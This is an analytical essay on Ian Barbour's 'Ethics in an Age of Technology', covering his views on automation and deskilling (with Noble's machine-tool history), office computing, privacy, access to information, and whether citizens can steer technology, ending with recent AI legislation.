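# Ian Barbour on computers, automation and information technology in "Ethics in an Age of Technology"

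## Barbour's book and the three views of technology it weighs

Ian Barbour's *Ethics in an Age of Technology* is about the moral problems of modern technology. Barbour (1923–2013) was an American physicist who became a leading scholar of science and religion. One of the book's nine chapters is about computers. He wrote the book at the start of the 1990s, when computers were common in offices but few people outside universities had used the internet.

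Barbour was born in Beijing and studied at the University of Chicago, where he was a teaching assistant to the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to the Gifford Lectures' page *Ian Barbour*, he finished his doctorate in 1949, taught physics at Kalamazoo College and enrolled at Yale Divinity School in 1953. He later held a chair in science, technology and society at Carleton College in Minnesota, and in 1999 he won the Templeton Prize for progress in religion.

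*Ethics in an Age of Technology* grew out of the Gifford Lectures, a series on natural theology that Scottish universities have hosted for more than a century. Barbour gave two sets of these lectures at Aberdeen. The first, on what science means for religious belief, became *Religion in an Age of Science* (1990). The second, given in 1990–91, was on ethics and became this book, which SCM Press published in London in 1992 and HarperSanFrancisco published in the United States in 1993.

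In the preface to his Gifford Lectures, Barbour begins with the assumption, common since the Industrial Revolution, that technology based on science would automatically bring progress. He counters it with disasters of the 1980s: the Challenger explosion, Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Computers had caused no comparable disaster, and his questions about them are less dramatic. He asks whether automation will leave people with meaningful work, who will have access to information, whether computers will centralise or decentralise decisions, and what people should expect of artificial intelligence.

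Part One of the book sets out the values at stake, Part Two applies them to three "critical technologies", and Part Three turns to the future. The Gifford Lectures' table of contents lists computers third among the case studies, after agriculture and energy. The chapter has four parts. The first, on work, covers automation and skill, the electronic office, and centralisation. The second, on citizens, covers access to information, programmers and users, and privacy and data banks (the period's term for large computerised stores of records). The third, on war and peace, covers military computers and computers in the Third World, and the fourth covers artificial intelligence and human nature. The order of the case studies matters a little, because readers who reach the computers chapter have already met large, centralised systems in agribusiness and nuclear power, along with smaller alternatives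 to both. This report draws its account of Barbour's position on computers from these headings, the preface and first chapter, summaries and reviews of the book, and his other writings.

Barbour sets out most of the book's theory in its first chapter, *Views of Technology*, from his Gifford Lectures. He defines technology as the application of organised knowledge to practical tasks by "ordered systems of people and machines", a deliberately broad wording adapted from the historian Arnold Pacey. A computer fits this definition when taken together with its operators, its owner and the office around it, but not on its own. He then sorts other writers into three groups, according to whether they see technology as a liberator, a threat or an instrument of power.

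### Technology as liberator

The optimists point to higher living standards, wider choice, more leisure and better communication. Computers are relevant mainly to the last two. They could take over much of the monotonous work that early industry created, and networks could instantly connect people across the world. Some enthusiasts imagined citizens voting in referendums by dialling codes on telephones wired to a computer.

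Emanuel Mesthene, a former director of Harvard's Program on Technology and Society, granted that every technology brings risks and argued that they should be managed rationally. He held that a new machine displaces some workers but creates work for others, and that newer technologies leave more room for creativity than dull assembly lines did. A clerk losing a filing job to a computer would not refute his view, because it already accounts for such losses.

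The sociologist Daniel Bell went further and forecast a "postindustrial" society in which power would rest on knowledge instead of property. Scientists and engineers would become the dominant class, and planners would settle public questions with decision theory and systems analysis. Computers would be useful to these planners, since such methods need a great deal of calculation.

Samuel Florman, an engineer, wrote several books against technology's critics. He thought that they romanticised the rural past, that alienation among industrial workers was rare, and that many people preferred comfortable routine to the strain of making decisions. He also wanted the public to leave technical questions to experts. He argued that no citizen can be adequately informed about acid rain or radioactive waste, and that public debate on such things produces anxiety and erratic politics. His examples were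 not about computers, but the argument applies easily to them, since few voters can read the software that holds their tax records.

Barbour does not dispute that citizens lack expertise, but he objects to what Florman concludes from it. He replies that people with power seldom use it objectively when their own interests are at stake, and that planners who feel sure they are acting for everyone are especially easy to corrupt. "Social controls over the controllers are always essential," he writes. He leaves how experts and citizens should share decisions to a later chapter, so at this stage he has given a reason to distrust rule by experts but not yet a working substitute.

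Barbour also replies that only fairly affluent groups and nations can afford the latest technology, which tends to preserve the gap between rich and poor, and that large systems are vulnerable to error, accident and sabotage. He answers Mesthene on jobs only in passing, remarking that capital-intensive technology adds to unemployment in many parts of the world. He also criticizes a view of history that he finds behind much of the optimism, that science produces technology and technology then acts on society, with no influence in the other direction. The 1933 Chicago exposition used the slogan "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." People who hold this view see little for governments to do, since they think consumers steer technology through what they buy. Barbour accepts private ownership and free markets as a framework, but he says that where wealth is uneven, the luxuries of a few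 outweigh the basic needs of many.

### Technology as threat

Barbour lists five harms that critics in the second camp attribute to industrial technology. Mass production and mass media make people alike. Narrowly measured efficiency crowds out everything that can't be counted. Relationships become impersonal, and organisations gain subtle means of manipulation, including electronic surveillance. Technologies form an interlocking system that no one seems to control. Workers lose any say over their work, which Marx called alienation and blamed on capitalist ownership, though later writers found it in state-run factories too.

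Jacques Ellul, a French social critic, gave the bleakest account. He used the word "technique" for a mentality of efficiency and rational order, which he saw spreading from industry into politics and private life and absorbing any opposition. Barbour considers the political scientist Langdon Winner's version of the argument sophisticated. Winner argued that if the requirements of a technical system determine decisions, it makes little difference whether politicians, executives or socialist managers are nominally in charge. On this account, a government office that buys a computer to help apply its rules will eventually change them to suit the computer.

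Ellul's position is a form of technological determinism, the thesis that technology drives social change and society can only adapt. Barbour distinguishes several versions of this thesis. Strict determinists hold that only one outcome is possible. Milder ones hold that technical systems have strong tendencies that enough committed people could partly resist, and others limit the claim to capitalist societies. Barbour adds that pessimists need not be determinists, because a person can believe that choices exist and still expect people to waste them out of greed.

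Not all the pessimists are determinists. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for caution. Because technology now has effects far off in time and place, and we predict them poorly, he thought policy should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Albert Borgmann, also a philosopher, wanted to keep some large industry but confine technology to supporting simpler, more engaging activities, such as making music or sharing a family meal. The psychologist David Kipnis found that people who control a technology come to look down on those without it, and that automation in particular gave engineers and managers more power over workers whose special skills they no longer needed. Kipnis is an odd fit among the pessimists because his argument is about who controls a technology, which is the third camp's subject.

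Barbour makes three points against the view of technology as a threat. First, technologies differ too much to be condemned wholesale, as a computerised office and a steel mill show. He cites Thomas Misa's survey of journal articles, which found that philosophers and historians of broad trends often claim that technology determines history, while scholars who study particular machines in detail usually notice the competing interests behind each design. Second, despair is self-fulfilling, because people who think nothing can change will leave the choices to technology's commercial sponsors. Third, the threat to personal and religious life comes from preoccupation with material progress, not from technology as such. The survey is the most useful part of this reply, but it is weaker evidence than Barbour suggests. Scholars will naturally see choices when they look closely at one machine and a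 drift when they look at two centuries, so both groups could be right.

### Technology as instrument of power

Barbour's own view is that technology is neither good nor evil in itself. It gives power to some people, and its effects depend on who designs, owns and uses it. But he argues that most technologies are not neutral, because their designers have already built particular purposes into them. Roger Shinn, a Christian ethicist and friend of Barbour's, describes technology on this view as "ambivalent rather than neutral" in *Exploratory Ethics* (1996).

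This rests on the social construction of technology, the thesis that technical designs result from choices by people and institutions and could have been different. Barbour's standard example is the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle. Inventors in the late nineteenth century built many kinds, for racers, workers, holidaymakers, men and women, and quarrelled over wheel sizes, seats, brakes and air tyres. Some cared about speed and others about safety. Barbour says that nothing in logic or engineering made the winning model necessary. A determinist could answer that one model still won almost everywhere.

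His workplace examples are harder to answer in that way. Men did the typesetting when it took physical strength. They went on excluding women from the compositors' unions when the work needed only typing and formatting skills, so strength cannot have been the whole reason. Barbour saw a similar pattern in computing around 1990, with men designing and programming the machines while women entered most of the data, often in jobs with no prospect of advancement. A study of three computerised industries in Britain found women working as low-paid operators and men controlling the equipment, a division that the keyboard did not require.

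Barbour calls his view of history "contextual interaction", meaning that science, technology and society all act on one another. His diagram of this view has six arrows, compared with two for the one-way view. He warns that some writers study the social forces on technology so closely that they forget how technology shapes society in return. In his first series of lectures, he had resisted the strong claim that social interests determine the content of scientific theories, because data also help determine it, but he finds the case for the social construction of technology "much stronger".

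Barbour also has political and religious reasons for this view. He argues that managers who serve corporations and government agencies make most decisions about technology, and that politics can change what institutions decide. Shinn was less hopeful that it could do so in practice. As a Christian, Barbour thinks this view is closest to the Bible's, which he describes as combining "celebration of human creativity and suspicion of human power".

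### The values behind the verdicts

The three camps also disagree about what matters most. Barbour works from a fixed list of values. The individual values are food and health, meaningful work and personal fulfilment. The social values are justice, economic development and participatory freedom, meaning a share in the decisions that affect one's life, at work as well as in politics. The environmental values are sustainable use of resources, protection of the environment and respect for all forms of life. Optimists put economic development first and look for freedom mainly in the market. Pessimists put personal fulfilment first and rank meaningful work as high as productivity. The third camp, which includes Barbour, tends to stress justice and participation.

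According to the Gifford Lectures' summary of the book, Barbour wanted to combine John Rawls's theory of justice with a broadly utilitarian ethics. Utilitarians judge an action or policy by the total good it produces. Rawls, an American philosopher, held that a just society first secures equal basic liberties and fair opportunity for everyone, and then allows inequalities of wealth and position only where they benefit the worst off.

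A hypothetical example shows why someone might want both the utilitarian principle and Rawls's. Suppose a computer network makes nine towns better off by 10 units each and leaves a tenth, too poor to connect, worse off by 5. The total gain is 85, so a simple utilitarian approves. Under Rawls's principle, the tenth town can object however large the total is. A planner who takes both principles seriously keeps the network and uses some of the 90 units gained to connect the tenth town. Barbour reaches a similar conclusion about computers. According to the summary, he thinks justice demands access to modern computing for the "information-poor", the people and countries without it.

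Barbour did not think such principles would produce policies by themselves. Mary Gerhart, in *Thinking Toward a Future* (1996), quotes his warning that any step from ethics to policy calls for "great tentativeness", because people who share a principle may still disagree about what a measure will do. In his *Response to Critiques of Ethics in an Age of Technology* (1996), Barbour explains that he wanted public choices argued in terms of values that Christians, Jews and others could agree on, such as justice and freedom, even where he had his own Christian reasons for holding them.

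### One machine tool, three judgements

Barbour names computer-controlled manufacturing as a field in which designers had choices. One example, though not his, is a metal-cutting lathe controlled by a computer program instead of a machinist.

An optimist would say that the lathe makes more parts, more accurately, and spares someone a repetitive job. The factory may need fewer machinists, but it will need people to write the programs and maintain the electronics. If the union objected to the layout of the shop, Florman would advise trusting the engineers.

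A pessimist would point to the machinist, who used to judge the cut by sound and feel but now loads metal and watches for a warning light while the lathe's program sets the pace. The owner may be decent and regret this, but competitors have bought the same lathe, and by Winner's argument a change of owner would not help.

Barbour's approach starts instead with whether the machinist or an office upstairs writes the programs. The next questions are whether the machinist can change a program when the metal behaves badly or the manufacturer has locked the panel, and who asked for the lock. Some people at the time were asking similar questions. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* quotes Harley Shaiken, a technical analyst at MIT, who believed that managers wanted computer control precisely to remove the skill that gave workers power over production, but he also said that eliminating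 skill entirely was possible and "not inevitable". With an open panel and some training, the same lathe could do well on productivity, meaningful work and participation together, whereas locking the panel serves productivity at the expense of the other two.

Evidence could help to decide between these judgements. If two factories buy the same lathe and end up with very different jobs, that counts strongly against strict determinism. If hundreds of factories buy it and the machinist's job shrinks in all of them, Barbour's view looks weaker, though he could reply that the factories may all have had the same sort of management. Testing that reply would require factories where the workers had a real say in how the machine was set up.

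## Automation, skill and jobs

Barbour briefly criticizes automation, writing that automated machines are replacing machine-tool operators. He considers efficiency and productivity worthwhile goals, but says they tend to crowd out concern for meaningful work and for workers' say in decisions on the job. He also thinks employers have often had reasons besides cutting labor costs for using machines. In the first chapter of his Gifford Lectures, he cites the spinning mule, which helped break the power of skilled textile workers' unions in nineteenth-century England.

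This puts him close to Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that managers separate planning work from doing it. They learn what skilled workers know, move that knowledge into an office, and leave simple tasks that lower-paid workers can do. This is deskilling, the redesign of a job so that it needs less skill and gives the worker less control. Braverman saw computer-controlled machinery as a powerful new way to do this.

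Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, thought that computers could either reduce workers' skills or add to them. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she distinguished between automating a job and "informating" it, her term for using computers to produce information about the work. Managers can withhold this information or share it with the operators. In the paper mills she studied, workers who had judged the pulp by touch and smell now sat in control rooms and had to reason from figures on a screen. They lost their old skill but could gain a new one if managers trained them and trusted them to act on what they saw.

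Optimists such as Mesthene and Florman expected dull work to decrease and new jobs to appear. Florman claimed that few industrial workers are alienated, but Barbour cites interviews by Studs Terkel and others, who found that resentment and a sense of powerlessness were widespread. Such interviews are better evidence of what bad jobs are like than of how common they are.

Barbour can agree with Braverman about what managers want, but he can't accept that they will inevitably get it, because he thinks designs could have been different. Machine tools are a good test of this because engineers had two designs to choose from.

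### Two ways to automate a machine tool

In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) traced how American industry made this choice. A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, shapes a part by cutting away metal. Traditionally the machinist moved the cutter with cranks and levers. Most of these machines make small batches of many different parts, so they need new instructions for each batch, unlike the equipment on a car assembly line. After the Second World War, engineers knew how to make a machine follow recorded signals, but producing the recording was hard.

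Under one system, record-playback, a machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while the machine recorded every motion on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed this system in 1946 and 1947. It needed no programmers or mathematics, and the machinist could correct mistakes before production began. Noble says it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, the same as its rival.

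In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer in an office describes the part on the blueprint mathematically, works out the cutter's path along as many as five axes, and breaks this path into hundreds or thousands of small instructions. The machine reads them as a numerical code, usually from punched tape. In theory, an unskilled operator can then load the metal, press a button and unload the finished part. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a working machine three years later.

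Numerical control prevailed over record-playback, and Noble gives several reasons for this that have little to do with labour relations. Record-playback could not produce the most complex aircraft parts that the air force wanted, and numerical control was expected to save more on templates and fixtures. The air force also spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and committed to paying for more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories.

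But Noble puts the most emphasis on managers' desire for control, partly because other histories had left it out. GE began its automation project soon after the biggest strike in its history, which machinists had led. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked instead for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE consulting engineer told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management" and saw nothing wrong with that.

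These remarks are good evidence of what managers hoped for, but weaker evidence that this hope decided the outcome, because the air force would have had reason to buy numerical control even if every machinist had been compliant. Noble's case is stronger for simpler parts, which record-playback could have made. Small firms never saw record-playback, though they might have found it useful.

The choice of design affected the machinists. Noble cites a 1968 study of British factories by Erik Christiansen, who found that machinists kept both their old pay scale and their control of the whole job only where the factory used record-playback or plugboard controls, which a skilled worker set up at the machine. The sample was small and included only six record-playback machines.

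### What happened on the shop floor

Numerical control did not deskill machinists as thoroughly as its promoters had hoped. Cutters wore down, castings were rough and programs contained errors, so someone had to watch the machines and adjust them. Many manufacturers first assigned unskilled people to this work, but they soon upgraded the job because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment.

Operators also still controlled the pace. Noble often found their speed dials set at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, but then had trouble producing usable parts because the operators could no longer make corrections. Noble criticizes Braverman for assuming that what managers intended was what happened in the factories.

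By the late 1970s, newer machines had their own small computers, and an operator could edit a program on the spot. Noble compared two factories that used the same types of machines. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers were allowed to edit programs, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed during the night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

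The other factory was a state-owned weapons plant in Kongsberg, Norway, with roughly as many employees and a similar line of aircraft parts and turbines. Its operators, all trained in programming, routinely did all the editing. They reordered cuts, added or removed steps, and sometimes changed a program's whole structure. Noble asked one programmer whether he minded people tampering with his work, and he answered that "the operator knows best". When a batch had gone well, the operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, and a programmer approved it for the factory's library.

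The Norwegian workers owed their position partly to their union, which in 1971 hired the government's Norwegian Computing Center to study the new technology without management's involvement. The study led to textbooks for shop stewards, agreements that gave the union a part in decisions about technology, and a new post, the "data shop steward". At Kongsberg, a former assembly worker in this post checked each proposed system for features that could monitor individual workers. A colleague was responsible for making sure he did not become a "technical man" who had lost touch with the shop floor. These arrangements are very close to what Barbour means by participatory freedom at work.

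The comparison covers only two factories, which differed in country, ownership and union strength as well as in their rules about editing. Those differences don't weaken Barbour's argument, because they are the social differences he expects to matter. The comparison refutes strict determinism, but it is weaker evidence against the milder versions, because Noble himself calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway.

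He also describes an experiment in which an American company let a group of workers run numerically controlled machines without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale rose, while absenteeism, turnover and scrap fell. But the company cancelled the scheme after a few years, saying it would cost too much to extend the workers' bonus to other areas. The union's business agent, who had supported the scheme as a shop steward, thought the company was afraid of losing control over its workforce.

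Noble returned to the subject in *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan firm Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected to the book in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He said that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, small businesses that make parts to order, and that most tool-and-die firms had fewer than ten employees. He also said he had never seen the new machines work well except under an experienced machinist, who now planned the cutting as well as carrying it out. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling".

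James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that Kuttner's figures did not match a 1983 industry survey, in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the machines. But he too thought that Noble had overstated how much automation deskills workers, and he noted that small shops' share of the machines was growing. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but his account of small shops is plausible. A shop with eight employees has no planning office to take over the skilled work, so the machinist learns to program. Zuboff's account fits these small shops better than Braverman's, which is more applicable to large firms.

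### The electronic office

Many more people worked in offices than at machine tools. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) put the number of office workers at about 45 million, or 45 percent of American workers. The agency did research for Congress, and two congressional committees had asked for this study. Its staff used case studies, interviews, workshops and an advisory panel that included computer manufacturers, trade unionists and the director of Nine-to-Five, an association of working women. They looked fifteen years ahead, so much of the study is informed forecasting.

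They expected the effects to come in three stages. First, an office replaces a typewriter or ledger with a computer but otherwise works as before, and productivity may even fall. Next, it changes who does what, and some people lose authority. Last, it does things that were impossible on paper, such as keeping a continuous count of its stock. Many offices in 1985 were still at the first stage. Labour made up about 85 percent of office operating costs, which gave employers a strong reason to keep automating.

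The jobs most at risk were in data entry, probably the largest category of computer-related clerical work. Clerks often typed in figures that another organisation's computer had just printed out. The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw that computers could instead exchange the data directly, scanners could read the page, or customers could do the typing themselves, as they already did at cash machines. Employers could also send the work to countries with lower wages or to clerks working at home.

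The quality of the remaining jobs was harder to predict. The agency thought that some clerks would take over tasks from junior managers and that people who were good at solving computer problems would find new careers. But many employers kept training short and specific to one system, partly because better-trained workers might leave, and this could keep clerks in their current jobs. Automation was also removing jobs between clerical work and junior management through which clerks had traditionally been promoted. The agency attributed some of these effects to managers' choices about equipment and the division of tasks, as does Barbour.

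### Women and data entry

The loss of those middle jobs mattered most to women and minorities, because some industries had opened such jobs to them only within the previous decade. Barbour, too, links women's dead-end jobs in data entry to the disappearance of middle-level jobs.

According to Gerhart, Barbour's long-term remedy is to eliminate bias, and in the short term he suggests computer literacy groups for women and support networks. She finds the short-term measures useful but too modest, and wants him to explain how the groups would help eliminate bias. She also asks for "more daring strategies" and for examples of institutions that have changed significantly, because without such examples readers might conclude that eliminating bias is unrealistic.

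Barbour responded to her objection to the word "landlord" in his chapter on agriculture. He promised to avoid the word and added some figures on women who own farms, but he did not return to data entry. The closest he came was in his reply to Shinn, where he said that discrimination was still severe but that women and minorities had opportunities "only dreamed of thirty years ago". That is a reason for hope, but it is not practical guidance for employers or unions.

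The 1985 forecasts seem to strengthen Gerhart's objection. A literacy group can prepare a data-entry clerk for a better job, but it can't help much if her employer has abolished the job above hers. She would also need a say in how the office divides its work, as the operators at Kongsberg had in their factory. Barbour's emphasis on participation points to this remedy more directly than the two short-term measures do.

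### The number of jobs

The Office of Technology Assessment was less optimistic than Mesthene about the number of jobs, but it was far from certain. Each task would need less labour, but demand for information would grow as it became cheaper. The agency thought the most likely result was slower growth in office jobs and perhaps, eventually, an absolute decline, though it noted that many organisations had hired more people after automating.

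Recent research leaves the effect of artificial intelligence on jobs similarly uncertain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

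So far, the evidence on total employment favors the optimists, although a steady total does not help a young person who cannot get a first job. Barbour was mainly concerned with the quality of work, and headcounts are a poor measure of that. The factories at Lynn and Kongsberg employed about the same number of people, but the quality of the work differed.

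## Privacy, access to information and the control of computers

Barbour sees computers and the information stored in them as sources of social power that people and nations hold very unequally, so he thinks justice requires access for the information-poor. But a lack of information is only part of the inequality. A credit bureau may know a great deal about a family that knows almost nothing about the bureau, and giving the family a computer would not change that.

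### Data banks and privacy

Before computers, people's records had some protection because they were hard to find. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, wrote in 1995 that privacy was protected "in an informal way" because medical, driving, library and tax records were scattered, and that connecting them would change this. The passage is in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, which also includes a warning that "a kid with a keyboard" could now reach information that had once required a door-to-door search.

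Joining records can also produce information that no single record contains. Suppose a library knows that a woman has borrowed two books on kidney disease, her employer knows that she takes every other Thursday off, and an oil company knows that she buys petrol on those days near a hospital 60 miles away. Each fact has many innocent explanations, but together they suggest an illness she may have told nobody about. A computer can join the three files if they share something, such as her name and date of birth. She gave each organisation its information willingly, so asking whether she consented to each record does not identify the harm done by joining them.

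The US Privacy Act of 1974 partly addressed this problem. It gave people the right to see and correct the records that federal agencies held on them, and it generally prevented agencies from sharing those records without the person's written consent. But it exempted any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected the information, and agencies interpreted this exemption broadly. In 1977 the department responsible for welfare began comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly.

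Such matching can catch real fraud, but it also flags innocent people. A program might check a million people on benefits, of whom 10,000 have undeclared jobs. If it finds all 10,000 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990,000, perhaps because two people have similar names, then 9,900 innocent people are flagged, almost half of the total. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 left matching legal but required agencies to make written agreements before matching records, to verify a match independently before cutting anyone's benefits, and to give the person a chance to contest it.

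Neither law applied to private marketing. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of discs with the names, addresses, estimated incomes and shopping habits of about 120 million Americans. Opponents spread the news partly by e-mail and online discussion groups, and about 30,000 people asked Lotus to remove their names. The companies withdrew the product in January 1991, before it went on sale.

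The withdrawal was a victory for privacy, but it preserved large companies' advantage, because Lotus had intended to sell small businesses the sort of lists that large companies could already buy. Barbour wants both privacy and wider access to information, and in this case they conflicted. One principle that would reconcile them is that people need information about powerful institutions more than businesses need information about private people, though the small businesses Lotus intended to serve would have disagreed.

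### Programmers and users

People can also be at a disadvantage when they use a computer themselves, because they can't see the choices its programmers made. The philosopher James Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, compared programming with building a house. Even the most detailed plans leave many decisions to the builder. Programmers also have to make such decisions, some of which are judgements about what matters. Once the program is running, these judgements work as rules, and its users may not know that anyone chose them.

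Moor's main example is SABRE, American Airlines' computerised reservation service. The program was biased towards American's flights, so it sometimes suggested one when a better flight was available. A rival, Braniff, sued American, claiming that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties. A passenger who took the suggested flight would probably not have known there was anything to complain about.

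Moor points out that without the bias, someone still has to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many flights to show at once, and how close to the requested time a flight must be to appear. Even alphabetical order favours an airline called American over one called United.

Programmers may not notice their own assumptions either. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a serious accident in 1979, trained on a computer that simulated malfunctions. It could simulate one fault causing another, but not two independent faults at once, which is what happened in the accident. The gap was unintentional, and the programmers corrected it soon afterwards.

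Moor thought computers kept creating "policy vacuums", situations in which people could do something new but had no adequate rules for it. Governments can sometimes fill these vacuums. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, prohibited reservation systems from favouring their owners' flights in this way. This supports Barbour's view that public choices can change a technical design. However, the airlines that complained about SABRE had lawyers and a financial reason to study it closely, and people refused a loan or a benefit by a biased program seldom have either.

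### Networks and centralised decisions

In the 1980s, some enthusiasts expected small computers and networks to spread power more evenly. J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, hoped that a large network linking home consoles and television sets would involve most citizens in government. But a network can spread information while decisions remain centralised.

A computer network can give managers more information while leaving them less to decide. In a hypothetical bank with 40 branches and no network, headquarters receives figures from the branches once a month, so it has to let branch managers decide on loans. After the bank installs a network, a clerk in any branch can look up any customer's account. But headquarters can now see every loan on the day it is made, and it can put a lending limit into the program that no branch manager can override.

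The same network would also let headquarters give the managers more freedom, since headquarters could spot a bad loan quickly. The bank's directors choose between these arrangements, much as the managers at Lynn and Kongsberg made different rules for the same machine tools. The machines, the information and the authority to decide can each be centralised or dispersed separately, which helps to explain why Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, called decentralisation "a very slippery concept".

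Winner also criticized the hope that computers would make society more equal without a struggle, calling it a "romantic dream". He thought this hope depended on a chain of assumptions, all of which he rejected: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information will therefore equalize power. A laid-off steelworker, for example, can find out exactly why the mill closed and still have no way to reopen it. Winner compared the idea that a home computer makes its owner a match for the National Security Agency to the idea that a hang glider makes its pilot a match for the US Air Force. He expected the greatest benefits to go to those who already had money, staff and position, such as large corporations, government bureaucracies and intelligence agencies.

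More information can even weaken participation. Moor describes how American television networks used computers to project the winner of the 1984 presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting. Those voters knew more than voters in earlier elections, but some may have felt less reason to vote.

The Lotus case is some evidence against Winner, since private individuals used networks to stop a product that two large companies wanted to sell. But they only had to oppose one product, which newspapers had described in detail. Getting a say in how a bank or government agency uses its computers every day is much harder, and Winner's argument is stronger there. His argument also applies to Barbour's demand for access, which would do little for equality unless people also gained participatory freedom.

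### Access for the information-poor

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University lists four conditions that a person must meet to have access to information: knowing that the information exists, having the equipment, being able to afford the service, and knowing how to use it. A government that donates computers to a poor school meets only the second condition. All four conditions are about receiving information, so someone could meet them all and still have no influence over what the computers are used for.

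Shinn argues that societies turn luxuries into needs, and he uses the telephone as an example. Socrates was not underprivileged for being unable to phone Protagoras, but a modern family without a phone has trouble finding work and is cut off from conversations that everyone else takes part in. Shinn's argument strengthens Barbour's case for treating access to computers as a matter of justice, even though people long lived without them. It also makes the duty to provide access open-ended, because each new technology that most people adopt can put the rest at a disadvantage again.

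The gap between countries was much larger than the gap within them. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Rich People's Computer?* (1999), information technology made up 10 percent of the American economy and 0.1 percent of Bangladesh's. The average American was also about 30 times richer, so the United States spent roughly 3,000 times as much per person on information technology.

Poor countries could not escape the problem just by buying computers. *Does the Third World need computers?* describes a dilemma for developing countries. Advanced technology makes them dependent in one way, but doing without it widens the gap with rich countries and may make them dependent in another. For instance, a ministry that buys a foreign mainframe will also need foreign spare parts and perhaps foreign engineers.

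Per Lind found that many policy makers were very confident that computers would help development, but there was almost no debate about whether computer models designed in the West suited the countries importing them. This is Moor's problem of hidden choices on an international scale. Programmers writing payroll software for Chicago might assume that every worker has a bank account and a fixed address. In a country where many do not, the software could make it harder to pay them.

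Paula Uimonen wrote in 1997 that the effects of the internet would depend on the society that adopted it, a view close to Barbour's. She asked whether only young, wealthy, educated, English-speaking people who were good with computers would count as members of the new information society. Even with free internet access, a village gains little if nobody there can read the language the pages are written in.

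### Can citizens steer technology?

Barbour's proposals all assume that citizens can influence how technology develops. According to the Gifford Lectures summary, he thinks that because modern technology is so technical, governments should ensure that citizens take part in controlling it. Florman had concluded from the same premise that the public should leave technical questions to experts.

In 1996, two of Barbour's commentators, Shinn and the Christian ethicist Robert Stivers, asked whether technology has a momentum of its own that makes it difficult or impossible to control. Shinn used the US Congress as his example. The framers of the Constitution assumed that members would understand the proposals they voted on, but by the 1990s members had to vote on many things they did not understand. Decisions moved to committees and their staffs, where the public could see less, and well-paid lobbyists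 supplied the technical expertise. Shinn therefore called the idea that the "age of information" had produced an informed citizenry "delusory". He and Barbour had both resisted Ellul's determinism, but he admitted that he found Ellul more persuasive than he wished.

Barbour replied that technology is hard to control because of economic and political institutions, not because of anything inherent in technology. His examples were corporate lobbying and campaign contributions. The distinction matters in practice because a country can change its rules on campaign money but can do little about a force inherent in technology.

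Some of Shinn's own evidence is about money and supports this reply. He cites a *Newsweek* estimate that interest groups spent at least $300 million to defeat health care reform in 1994, more than the Democratic and Republican presidential nominees had spent in 1988 and 1992 combined. But Barbour's reply does not address Shinn's other point, that legislators vote on matters they don't understand. Even without lobbyists, they would find a reactor design or a large program hard to judge. Institutions can reduce this ignorance, and Congress had one for that purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995.

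A determinist could also question Barbour's distinction between technology and institutions. Companies that profit from a new technology can use the money to lobby for it, so the technology's growth helps fund its political protection. Barbour could answer that laws still determine how much political influence money can buy. Comparing countries with strict and loose limits on campaign money would test his claim better than American examples alone.

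### The case of AI

Artificial intelligence is a useful test because it changes quickly and its developers can afford to lobby against rules they dislike. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of the most advanced systems.

In 2025 California and New York went further, passing laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The state laws fit Barbour's view. If the technology were beyond political control, the state legislatures should have failed to control it, as Washington did. There is also evidence of the corporate influence he complained about. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he did so because it singled out large models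 whether or not their uses were risky, so the lobbying may not have been decisive. Shinn could cite the same episode, since the companies that opposed the bill also had much of the expertise needed to judge it.

But the state laws require disclosure and do not limit the pace of development. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A determinist would say legislators are adapting to AI without directing its development.

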